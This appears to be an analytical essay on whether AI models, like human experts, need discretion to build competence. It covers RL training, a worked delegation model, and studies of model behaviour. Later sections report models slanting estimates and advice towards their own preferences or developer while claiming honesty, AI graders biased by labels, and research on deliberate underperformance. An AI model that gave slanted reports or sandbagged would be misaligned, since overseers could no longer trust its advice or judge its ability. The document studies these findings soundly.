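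The study's five procedures ranked in the same order for autonomy and competence. Sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach, ranked highest, with 60.4% for autonomy and 48.6% for competence. Heller myotomy, which cuts muscle at the lower end of the gullet, ranked lowest, with 26.4% and 17.4%. A practice effect would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how hard or how common the operations are. The same surgeon also gave both ratings after each case. The evaluations were voluntary, with a median of two per resident, and included no comparison with earlier generations of trainees. They show a gap in readiness but don't establish that lost independence caused it.

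*Early Autonomy* reports that most surveyed directors of fellowships, which many surgeons take after residency, said a lack of independence had delayed their fellows' progress. It is less clear how many fellows arrive unprepared. *Early Autonomy* reports that 42% of directors thought incoming fellows could not perform 30 minutes of a major procedure independently, while *Models and Metrics* reports that 66% of incoming fellows were unprepared to operate unsupervised for 30 minutes.

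Better evidence that practice matters comes from comparisons among trainees. *Models and Metrics* cites a finding that only 7.7% of surgical residents felt confident performing common procedures alone, and that these residents had completed significantly more unassisted cases. In a Portuguese national survey cited in *Elective Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Performed by Residents*, residents' sense of readiness correlated with their operating experience but not with the time they spent studying. If motivation alone explained readiness, study time should have mattered too. But both findings depend on trainees' self-assessments, which can be misleading. Dann and colleagues found that residents rated themselves competent in 20.6% of cases, while their supervisors rated them competent in 35.8%.

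Skill can also lead to autonomy. *Surgical resident experience with common bile duct exploration* compared residents who had earlier evaluations for that operation with residents who had none. Supervisors rated 59% of the experienced residents ready for practice, against 18% of the others. They also gave little or no active help to 70% of the experienced residents, against 34% of the others. The experienced residents had probably learned something from their earlier cases, and supervisors who saw this could safely step back. If so, a simple correlation between autonomy and skill will overstate how much autonomy teaches.

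### Learning without latitude

Trainees can have less independence without getting less practice. Although they did fewer of their hip replacements alone, they led a growing share of all hip replacements, up from 38.6% to 47.6%. The share they led under supervision nearly doubled, from 14.5% to 28.2%. Supervision takes little away from a trainee's practice if the consultant watches quietly, but if the consultant takes over at every difficult step, the trainee misses the practice they most need. The practice effect therefore depends on how often the supervisor intervenes, which can't be determined from a record of who was in the room.

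Most British surgical trainees become competent at hernia repair even though many of their operations are supervised. *Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training* found that final-year trainees did 56.5% of their inguinal hernia repairs unsupervised, and that 89.7% of them held a level 4 award, a high formal rating of competence, for the operation. At one American centre, by contrast, about 40% of faculty said that trainees could not do the repair independently at any stage. The British study suggests that Britain's longer training, and the greater autonomy that comes with it, may explain the difference.

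Drills and simulators separate practice from authority more completely. A pilot can practise an engine failure dozens of times in a simulator without being in charge of an aircraft. She still needs freedom to act and make mistakes, but only in the simulator. This works best for situations that trainers can reproduce in advance, and nobody builds a simulator to teach something as specific as what one agency has promised about one river.

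The incentive to learn can also come from sources other than discretion. Bank examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have to pass a demanding three-part examination within their first few years, and private employers value the skills it certifies. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, note that many examiners leave at around that stage. In 2011, 8.7% of the bureau's staff left government, compared with 4.6% at the Treasury bureau that manages public debt, where staff learn skills that are worth little outside government. Gailmard and Patty exclude portable skills from their theory, so the examiners don't contradict it, but they do count against the broader claim that human experts build skill only when they have latitude to use it.

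So "only" is wrong as a general claim about human experts. A narrower claim is still plausible: latitude matters most for local skills that no exam certifies and no other employer rewards, and for experience that people can get only by making real decisions. The permit official's knowledge of her river fits both descriptions. Even there, the evidence is stronger on the direction of the effect than on its size, because none of these studies measures how much skill an expert permanently loses under tight control.

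## Where does an AI model's competence come from?

Like a human expert, an AI model needs experience. It gets a great deal, mostly before any customer gives it a job. Its developer chooses the tasks, pays for the computers and arranges the setting so that mistakes do little harm.

### Reading and trying

In pre-training, a model predicts each next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the pieces that actually came next more likely. Predicting the next line of a toxicology report is easier for a model that has learned some toxicology, so over billions of examples the weights come to hold a lot of general knowledge. At this stage, the model learns from people's work without acting on anything itself.

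Reinforcement learning then trains the model to act. The developer sets a task whose result a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding problem with tests. The model makes several attempts, which differ because its outputs are partly random. Training then makes the steps in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. In a common version, each attempt is weighted by its score minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

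The training procedure changes the weights whether or not the model will ever benefit from the skill, so these rewards are not an incentive in the economists' sense.

### A copy of the workplace

Composer 2 is a programming model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained the model in a close copy of the environment it would work in. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights, and continued its pre-training on data dominated by code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning on tasks that reflect the most common uses of its product.

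Each attempt runs on its own virtual machine, which holds a codebase and a full set of development software, including a browser. The model can read and edit files, run commands, and search the code or the web, with much the same tools as in the finished product. Tools that depend on Cursor's servers use a duplicate of those servers. One cluster can hold hundreds of thousands of these machines, so nobody could approve each step by hand. Cursor still limits the model by filtering internet traffic to contain any effect on the outside world, and sometimes by removing tools or checking their use more strictly than the product does.

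The model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments and using the terminal for everything, so Cursor added rewards to correct behaviour like this.

Cursor also decided how much effort should cost. In Aghion and Tirole's model, effort has a cost g(e) that the agent bears and the principal cannot change. Composer 2's training instead deducts a penalty from the reward:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

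The penalty for one more unit of effort is (1+kx)^(−q), where x is a weighted count of the text, tool calls and turns that an attempt has used, and k and q set how quickly the penalty falls as x grows. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, for example, the penalty is 1 at the start of a task and 0.1 after 99 units. The model therefore learns to finish easy jobs quickly and to keep going on hard ones.

On CursorBench, a set of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. The gains were smaller on public tests in Cursor's harness, where scores rose from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 65.1% to 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which is mostly bug fixes. So the model improved most on the kind of work its training had imitated most closely. Pre-training also contributed. In a trial with a smaller model,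 versions that extra pre-training had made better at predicting Cursor's code also earned more reward in an identical round of reinforcement learning.

Practice still builds competence here, but it happens during training rather than in use. Composer 2 learned by acting, and it needed the freedom to make mistakes, as a pilot does in a simulator. Cursor gave it that freedom on machines the company controlled, before any customer had decided how much to allow. A customer who later insists on approving every edit does not undo what the model learned.

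A developer can move practice in this way only if it can copy the workplace and check the results. Software meets both requirements because a copied codebase behaves like the original and tests can quickly show whether the code works. Permit work meets them less well. A developer could invent thousands of applications and check whether each draft permit cites the right statute, but it would have to wait years to see how a discharge limit affected a real river.

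### Does practice add ability or bring it out?

Reinforcement learning may teach a model little and mainly make it more consistent at things it could already do. In that case, pre-training had largely settled the model's capability before any practice began. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, usually with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

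$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model (the base model) solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so the average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only the first.

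In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one comparison of models with 32 billion weights, the base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained model when each had 128 attempts. The base models were also quite likely to produce the trained models' solutions. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions could solve problems that its base model could not.

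One objection is that base models may reach right answers by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct, and by that measure the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts. But lucky guesses can't explain all of the base models' right answers. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one set, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

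A model can also learn while its score at 256 attempts falls. If it solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is already almost certain to solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can hardly raise the score. That training can still make the model's attempts more alike, which hurts on problems that need an unusual approach. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed a model through training and found that it learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model could solve. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, penalising the failures, its score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

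Even so, the training method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea mostly preserved the base model's range. Given 256 attempts per problem, the trained model tied with the base model or beat it by less than half a point on three of four tests. The ten-point gain on the fourth test amounts to three problems out of thirty.

Researchers also disagree about whether longer training would help. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning may narrow a model's range at first and widen it if training continues. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a similar argument from the ProRL project that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped too soon. But when Chen and colleagues increased training from 5 to 20 passes through their problems, the score at 256 attempts fell from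 75.2% to 70.6% and the single-attempt score barely changed. Longer training probably helps only if it keeps adding tasks the model cannot yet do.

What a model learns from reinforcement learning also depends on what the base model can already do. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they had learned separately. *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, found that models learned to solve longer combinations only if their earlier training had included some short ones.

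*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Qu taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings, one that rotates the string and one that adds three to its first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved a test problem that combined them in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then left two models at zero, while the third reached 48%. According to its training logs, the third model had already been able to solve 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once. When Qu first gave the models 100 worked examples of combined problems, all three had some successes, and reinforcement learning raised their single-attempt scores by 27 to 43 percentage points. In these experiments, reinforcement learning helped only models that already succeeded occasionally, because the others had no successful attempts to reinforce.

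Most of these experiments involve a model that reasons alone and then gives an answer. Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might add more if models could interact with an environment over many turns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that need two searches, the second depending on the first, such as "What nationality is this film's director?" Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the base model solved 77 and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A third version, trained to imitate correct searches for the same training problems, solved 73.

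The gain over the base model could be chance. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, but it also gained three and lost three on mathematics problems unrelated to its training. The advantage over imitation is more convincing, because the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator couldn't, while the imitator solved only one that the other model couldn't. Both had studied the same problems, but only the model trained by reinforcement learning had tried its own approaches. This comparison is about as close as the research comes to a controlled test of the practice effect in AI. It doesn't show that practice always beats imitation, since Yue and colleagues found that imitation worked well when the teacher was a stronger model.

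Practice over many turns seems to be most useful for teaching a model to recover from its own mistakes, which it can hardly learn without the freedom to make some. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put base and trained models in identical positions partway through a task. In programming, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of positions. After the researchers inserted an error, that figure rose to 67.3%, and the trained model completed 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The trained models did better with plenty of turns, however many attempts each model had, but with few turns their advantage shrank and on some tasks reversed.

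Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. Composer 2 is an exception. Cursor found that the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during reinforcement learning, which suggests that realistic practice can improve a large model's ability as well as its consistency.

Whichever side is right, the developer has done this training before an agency installs the model. If practice only brings out abilities the model already has from pre-training, a user could in principle draw out the rest by asking for hundreds of attempts. That helps a programmer whose tests can identify a good one. But an agency can't issue 256 versions of a permit and see which works, so for its purposes a model that succeeds 90% of the time is more competent than one that succeeds 10% of the time. If practice adds ability, what a model can do depends on where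 it was free to practise. Real work may offer experience that no simulator contains, and later training could use it.

### Skill before permission

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of what it could already do. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes it finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February. On 7 April, the company announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

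Anthropic attributes the model's security skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained it on security tasks at all. So the skill appeared without any customer giving the model authority over a network, and apparently without Anthropic intending it.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the size of the jump by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit flaws. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

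The improvement in finding flaws is harder to judge. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a code library that people and other AI tools had already checked heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The restriction also rested on the model's ability to exploit flaws, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release. Epoch AI found a clear jump in that ability.

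Anthropic restricted who could use the model and for what purpose, which is different from limiting what a system may do without approval. Epoch AI also notes that the April version was much stronger than an early internal one, so development may have continued while staff were using the model, and their use may have contributed. Still, Mythos Preview had its skill before the partners had permission to use it, whereas surgical trainees gain skill and independence together, each partly because of the other. Anthropic was also not waiting for the model to learn more before it widened access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that general release depended on better safeguards against misuse.

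### The same weights, different scores

The same model weights can produce quite different scores, so calling capability "fixed" can wrongly suggest that a model has one level of skill.

A model's competence depends partly on how much computing time it is given. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated attack against a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces in which a model reads and writes text, and the results were still improving at that limit. With a tenth of the tokens, the same model would have scored lower, even though its weights were unchanged.

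The harness matters too. Cursor tested other companies' models in its own harness and listed the results beside the scores that their developers had published. These are the percentages for Terminal-Bench:

| Model | In Cursor's harness | Published by the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| GLM-5 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 | 50.8 |

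The two figures differ by 1.7 to 12.5 points, and the best model in one column is second in the other. The harness doesn't explain all of this, because OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, which Cursor counted as failures. Chance could also account for the smaller differences.

Instructions may also matter. For SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor added only a short request to solve the problem, with no advice about writing or running tests. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in this setup, compared with the 73.0% its developer had published. That 7.9-point gap is nearly as large as the 8.6 points Composer 2 gained over Kimi K2.5 from all its extra training, when both ran in Cursor's harness.

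Training therefore fixes how well a model will do with given tools, instructions and computing time. The deployer controls much of what the model is given and can change it at any point without changing the weights, even before the system has built up any memory or skill files of its own. An agency that gives its permit model no access to river monitoring data and accepts its first short answer will get less competent work than the same weights could produce.

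## If training supplies the skill, what does limiting discretion still cost?

Suppose training gives the permit system all the skill it needs, and nothing the agency does will change that skill. Limiting the system's discretion can still do harm, because discretion served two purposes for the human official. It gave her a reason to study the river, since what she learned helped her get her way over its permits, and it let her knowledge affect the decisions. *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (Stephenson, 2011) describes a trade-off between these purposes, in which the rules that make the best use of information once an official has it may not be the ones that encourage her to gather it. A trained system doesn't need the incentive to learn, but it still needs enough discretion for its knowledge to affect the decisions.

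### A worked example

With a small change, Gailmard and Patty's model can illustrate the difference numerically. The simplified version below has a single period and uses invented numbers, and it is not one of their results.

An agent with discretion D can adjust a river's standard discharge limit by any amount x between −D and D. The outcome is x + ω, where ω stands for river conditions that only an expert can see and is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The principal wants an outcome of 0, while the agent wants 0.2, perhaps because it gives a little more weight to applicants' costs. Each party's loss is the distance between the actual outcome and the one it wants.

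An agent that knows ω gets as close to 0.2 as its discretion permits. If D is 0.4 and ω is 0.5, it sets x to −0.3 and gets exactly what it wants. If ω is 0.9, it would need −0.7 but can go no further than −0.4, so the outcome is 0.5. Averaged over all values of ω, the principal's loss for any D up to 0.8 is

$$L(D)=\frac{(1-D)^2+0.4D}{2}$$

The term (1−D)² comes from river conditions that the agent can see but isn't allowed to fully correct, and it shrinks as discretion grows. The term 0.4D comes from the agent's different preference, and it grows because more discretion lets the agent reach 0.2 more often. The principal's loss is lowest at D = 0.8, where it is 0.18.

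The agent also gains from knowing ω. Without that knowledge, its best choice is x = 0.2, which gives an average loss of 0.50. Knowing ω lowers the loss to 0.04 at D = 0.8, a gain of 0.46, and to 0.20 at D = 0.4, a gain of 0.30. The table compares a human, for whom learning ω adds 0.40 to the loss, with a trained agent that already knows it.

| Discretion D | Value of knowing ω to the agent | Principal's loss with the human | Principal's loss with the trained agent |
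|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (no effective limit) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the principal halves discretion from 0.8 to 0.4, the human official stops learning and the principal's loss rises from 0.18 to 0.52. The principal can then reduce the loss to 0.50 by withdrawing discretion altogether, since an uninformed official only pulls policy towards the official's own preference. With the trained agent, the loss rises only to 0.26. So training avoids 0.26 of the 0.34 increase seen with the human, the part that comes from knowledge the official never acquires. The other 0.08 remains because the agent cannot fully use what it knows.

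The saving disappears if the principal grants no discretion at all. She then loses 0.50 with either agent, because a trained agent that may neither act nor advise is no more useful than an ignorant one.

The loss from limiting discretion also rises more smoothly for a trained agent, so a limit that is slightly too tight does only slightly more harm. But the human keeps learning until D falls to 0.6, when the principal has lost only an extra 0.02. If she cuts discretion any further, her loss jumps to 0.52. A manager of people therefore has to guess where they will stop learning, and a wrong guess does a lot of harm.

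Sometimes a human will acquire knowledge only if she is given more discretion than would be best for using it. If the effort of learning ω reduced her payoff by 0.49, she would learn it only if D were at least 1. The principal would accept this, though it would raise the principal's loss from 0.18 to 0.19. The extra 0.01 serves only to reward her for learning ω, and Gailmard and Patty call such rewards "policy rents". A trained agent doesn't need this reward. So there is some truth in the view that AI systems can do with less discretion than human experts, but in this example the right amount is 0.8, not zero.

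### When a tight limit is right

These losses depend on the agent wanting nearly the same thing as the principal. If it wanted 0.6 instead of 0.2, the best limit for the principal would be D = 0.4, with a loss of 0.42, and loosening it to 0.8 would raise her loss to 0.46. A limit that wastes one system's knowledge may therefore prevent harm in an equally skilled system with different aims.

Tight limits also make sense when conditions vary little. Suppose river conditions varied only between −0.2 and 0.2, and the agent's preferred choice was always 0.2 away from the principal's target. The agent should then have no discretion, however well informed it was, because the standard limit would miss the target by only 0.1 on average. Routine permits may be like this, so limits should do most of their harm in unusual cases.

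A principal often won't know what her AI system is aiming for. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) criticises the standard economic models for assuming that she does. In the example, if she thinks 0.2 and 0.6 equally likely, her best choice is a limit of about 0.67, between the limits she would set if she knew which was right.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should trust an agent with every possible decision only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. By their test, she should trust it if she would come to agree with its choices after learning what it believes and values. Trusting it with one kind of decision requires much less alignment, because the agent's greater knowledge can make up for a moderate difference in values. That favours limits that vary by task over a single level of discretion for the whole system.

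They add a complication that the worked example leaves out. An agent with more options may face different problems, as well as handling the same ones better. A permit system with authority to negotiate directly with firms would face high-stakes bargaining that no official had faced before. The principal then has to compare sets of problems as well as decisions, and more discretion could leave her worse off even if the system handled each problem better than she would.

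### Advice instead of authority

If the system reported ω truthfully, the principal could set x to −ω herself and lose nothing. This is better for her than granting any amount of discretion, because she can use all of the system's information without its preference affecting the choice.

Honest advice would not work as well with the human official. Suppose she could only advise, and her director acted on every report. If she learned ω, the outcome would always be 0 and she would lose 0.20, compared with 0.52 if nobody knew ω. That gain of 0.32 is less than the 0.40 she would give up to learn ω, so she wouldn't learn it. With these numbers, honest advice can replace discretion only if the adviser already has the knowledge, which training provides.

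Advice is much less useful if the adviser reports whatever will produce the outcome it wants. A system that wanted an outcome of 0.2 could understate ω by 0.2, and a principal who trusted the report would deliver that outcome. If she learned to correct for this, the system would have reason to understate ω further, and eventually she could not believe any precise report. In the most informative equilibrium of the example, the system can credibly tell her only whether ω is above or below 0.4. Her loss is 0.29, slightly more than if she let the system act with half the optimal amount of discretion.

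Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that this pattern is general. A principal does better to delegate to an informed agent than to ask for its advice, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to her own uncertainty. Later work found exceptions. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) finds that a decision maker who is unsure of the expert's bias may do better to keep control and ask for advice. *Accept or Reject*, which studies decisions such as whether to approve a loan, finds that advice beats delegation when the principal has private information of her own. The permit agency fits both exceptions. It doesn't know exactly what its system aims for, and its director may remember something the system has no record of, such as a promise to a town.

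Current models don't fit neatly into either the honest or the strategic case. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' values affect the information they give. They asked each question in several versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer. In one task, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total and mentions that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on a particular side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that helped the good cause. In one case, where the donation depended on an estimate below 40 million, the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning started at 54 million and came down in steps to 36 million, with repeated assertions that each number was honest.

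Some of the other tests were closer to ordinary advice. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI. Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases as small. They also developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results don't rank the models fairly. But the results show that a system with no career to protect can give slanted advice, and that a principal may not be able to detect the slant by reading the system's reasoning.

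A slant of this kind may be easier to correct than a strategic one. If the permit system always understated ω by 0.2 and didn't adapt to the agency's response, the agency could add 0.2 to every report and lose nothing. It could measure the bias as Betley and colleagues did, by giving the system the same case many times with one detail changed. This would be harder to do with an official, who would remember the earlier versions. However, the agency would have to guess which details matter, and a correction that works for farms might be wrong for paper mills.

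### Signing what nobody has checked

Even an honest adviser may end up making the decision. In a discussion paper, Deimen and Szalay describe an equilibrium in which an expert honestly shares conclusions but not the observations behind them, and the person being advised accepts those conclusions as stated. The result is the same as delegating the decision to the expert, whoever has formal authority.

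In the worked example, a principal who cannot judge the system's draft permits, and so approves them all, gets an outcome of 0.2 each time and loses 0.20. She would lose more, 0.26, if she cut discretion to 0.4, because approving every draft uses all of the system's knowledge and the limit does not. But routine approval wastes staff time and gives her no protection. If the system wanted 0.6, she would lose 0.60 by approving every draft, compared with 0.42 under a firm limit of D = 0.4.

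Approving without checking can still be reasonable. If finding out ω for herself would take effort equivalent to a loss of less than 0.20, the principal should do so and set the limit she wants. If it would take more, she should sign as long as she believes the system's target is within 0.5 of her own, because refusing every draft and keeping the standard limit would mean a loss of 0.50. The closer the target is to hers, the less reason she has to check. If it is only 0.05 away, even a check that took effort equivalent to 0.06 would not be worthwhile. Principals may therefore stop checking just as a system becomes reliable, and then fail to notice when an update changes its target.

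A veto is not much better if the principal can't tell which drafts to reject. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One likely reason is that an expert who expects a veto will propose whatever is most likely to pass.

The agency could ask a second AI system to judge the drafts, but that system could have biases too. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled as coming from different models. Every agent scored answers higher when the label named a more capable model. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

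### Does a model hold back effort?

The worked example also assumes that a trained agent will find out ω in every case without an incentive. But even a skilled permit system has to open the right files, compare the readings and notice when something is missing. If it works harder when it has a stake in the result, limits on its discretion could reduce its effort, and part of the problem with human agents would return.

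Promises of money seem to make no difference to models' accuracy. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Average accuracy was 68.1% when the instructions said there was no payment and 68.6% when they promised $0.50 for every correct answer. Telling the models to act as human participants didn't change this.

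A model can adjust its effort by writing a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before it answers, and Cursor trained Composer 2 to vary how much work it does with the difficulty of the task. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that models have no effort to adjust because a fixed computation produces every answer. The experiment also left little room for extra effort, because it limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and average accuracy was already at least 90% on four of the eight tasks.

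Money may also be the wrong reward because models cannot spend it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) instead offered models outcomes based on the models' stated preferences. They first asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving particular numbers of people or animals, and built a ranking for each model that correctly predicted about 94% of its other choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Three other models compared the entries without being told which outcome was at stake.

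Entries written for an outcome that the model ranked high won 51.2% of comparisons with entries written for one it ranked low, which is indistinguishable from chance. Neither larger differences in ranking nor letting the models reason before they wrote essays helped. But when the instructions stressed the importance of the competition and the need to perform well, entries won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without that encouragement. Part of this difference may be due to length, since the encouraged entries were longer and the judges tended to favour longer ones. But the judges also tended to prefer more fluent translations and essays with stronger arguments.

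So these models could do better work, and a plain request was enough to get it. In the delegation problem, an agency that wants more effort from its system can therefore ask for it without offering discretion in return. However, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that telling models about an incentive had no effect in four tasks where the incentive merely restated a goal they already had. It concludes that such incentives need to change the actual scoring or decision rule.

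It seems easier to discourage models than to motivate them. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested five older models with short messages before each task, including the promise of a $1,000 reward. Encouraging messages and threats of punishment raised the motivation the models reported, but had mixed effects on their work. Messages that called the task meaningless or the effort futile reliably made the work worse. An agency could send a similar message by accident if it told its system that officials usually ignore its recommendations. Nahum and colleagues didn't test that, and if it were a problem, the agency could leave the sentence out.

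Zhou and Ackerman found a similar asymmetry. The models' ranking of ordinary outcomes did not affect the quality of their entries, but quality fell when success would benefit a harmful cause, which their training had probably taught them to avoid. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no cause, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

The closest thing to a direct test of latitude is a small exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues. They told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Models tended to make more attempts the more they said they liked a donation to the recipient, with correlation coefficients of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

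In one version, the model could choose the recipient. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made more attempts in this version than for any recipient the researchers named, even though the named recipients included the ones these models chose. For GPT-5.5, free choice ranked ninth of the 15 conditions. The Claude and Gemini results resemble the human incentive effect, since more latitude led to more effort. But the experiment measured persistence with a broken tool, which is not the same as good work and builds no skill.

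The writing and bitcoin experiments may have produced conflicting results because they measured different things. A preference could affect how long a model persists without affecting how well it writes. The experiments also used different models, and Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced ones because of cost. So it is too early to say that no AI system has a stake in its own effort.

Even if a system did have such a stake, moderate limits might matter little. In the worked example, suppose finding out ω takes the trained agent an effort of 0.05, an eighth of what it takes the human. Knowing ω is worth 0.30 to the agent at D = 0.4 and 0.16 at D = 0.2, so it would still make the effort in both cases. It would stop only when D fell below about 0.06.

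Deliberate underperformance would be a more serious problem for the argument. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reviews research finding that models have sometimes deliberately performed below their ability. If a system did this in response to limits on its discretion, the agency would lose more than the worked example implies, because the system would withhold knowledge even from decisions it was free to make. Its advice would also become less useful, and its record would make it look less capable than it was.

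A system that withholds effort may have goals quite different from the agency's. The agency would then have good reason to keep its limits tight, so more latitude would not be the obvious remedy. Unlike an official who stops learning, the system would still have the skill in its weights and could return to full performance as soon as its reason for holding back was gone. But the agency might not discover that skill, because the poor record would look like evidence that the system had never been good enough to trust.

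## Does an AI system improve with use while its weights stay the same?

An AI system that handles permits can still improve with frozen weights if its harness keeps notes for later applications, such as a note about the promise to the town. Whether latitude in use adds little to skill depends partly on how much these notes improve the system's work, and on whether the system needs latitude to build them up or only feedback.

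### How a system learns with frozen weights

The *Continual Learning Exam* treats this kind of learning as a special case of its general formula:

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

The weights θ come out of the update as they went in, and the experience e changes only the harness state s. In practice, the update usually works like this:

1. The system finishes a piece of work, such as a draft permit.
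2. Feedback arrives. It may be a verdict that the work was right or wrong, or a correction that gives the right answer.
3. The model rereads its work together with the feedback and writes a short lesson.
4. The harness saves the lesson in a memory or a skill file.
5. When a similar case comes up, the model or the harness searches the saved lessons, and the model reads what the search finds before it acts.

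A memory usually holds many short notes. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable package for one class of tasks. It contains a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. People can write skills too, so the lessons in a harness need not come from the system's own experience.

An official chooses whether to spend an evening on old files, but a harness can run the third step after every case. Learning doesn't depend on the system's motivation, so the incentive effect has no obvious role here.

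### Four attempts at the same banking tasks

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this process on 97 simulated banking tasks. In each task, the AI system talks to a customer played by another model, looks up the bank's rules in a collection of about 700 documents, and makes changes to a database. The system succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. It attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four successive rounds.

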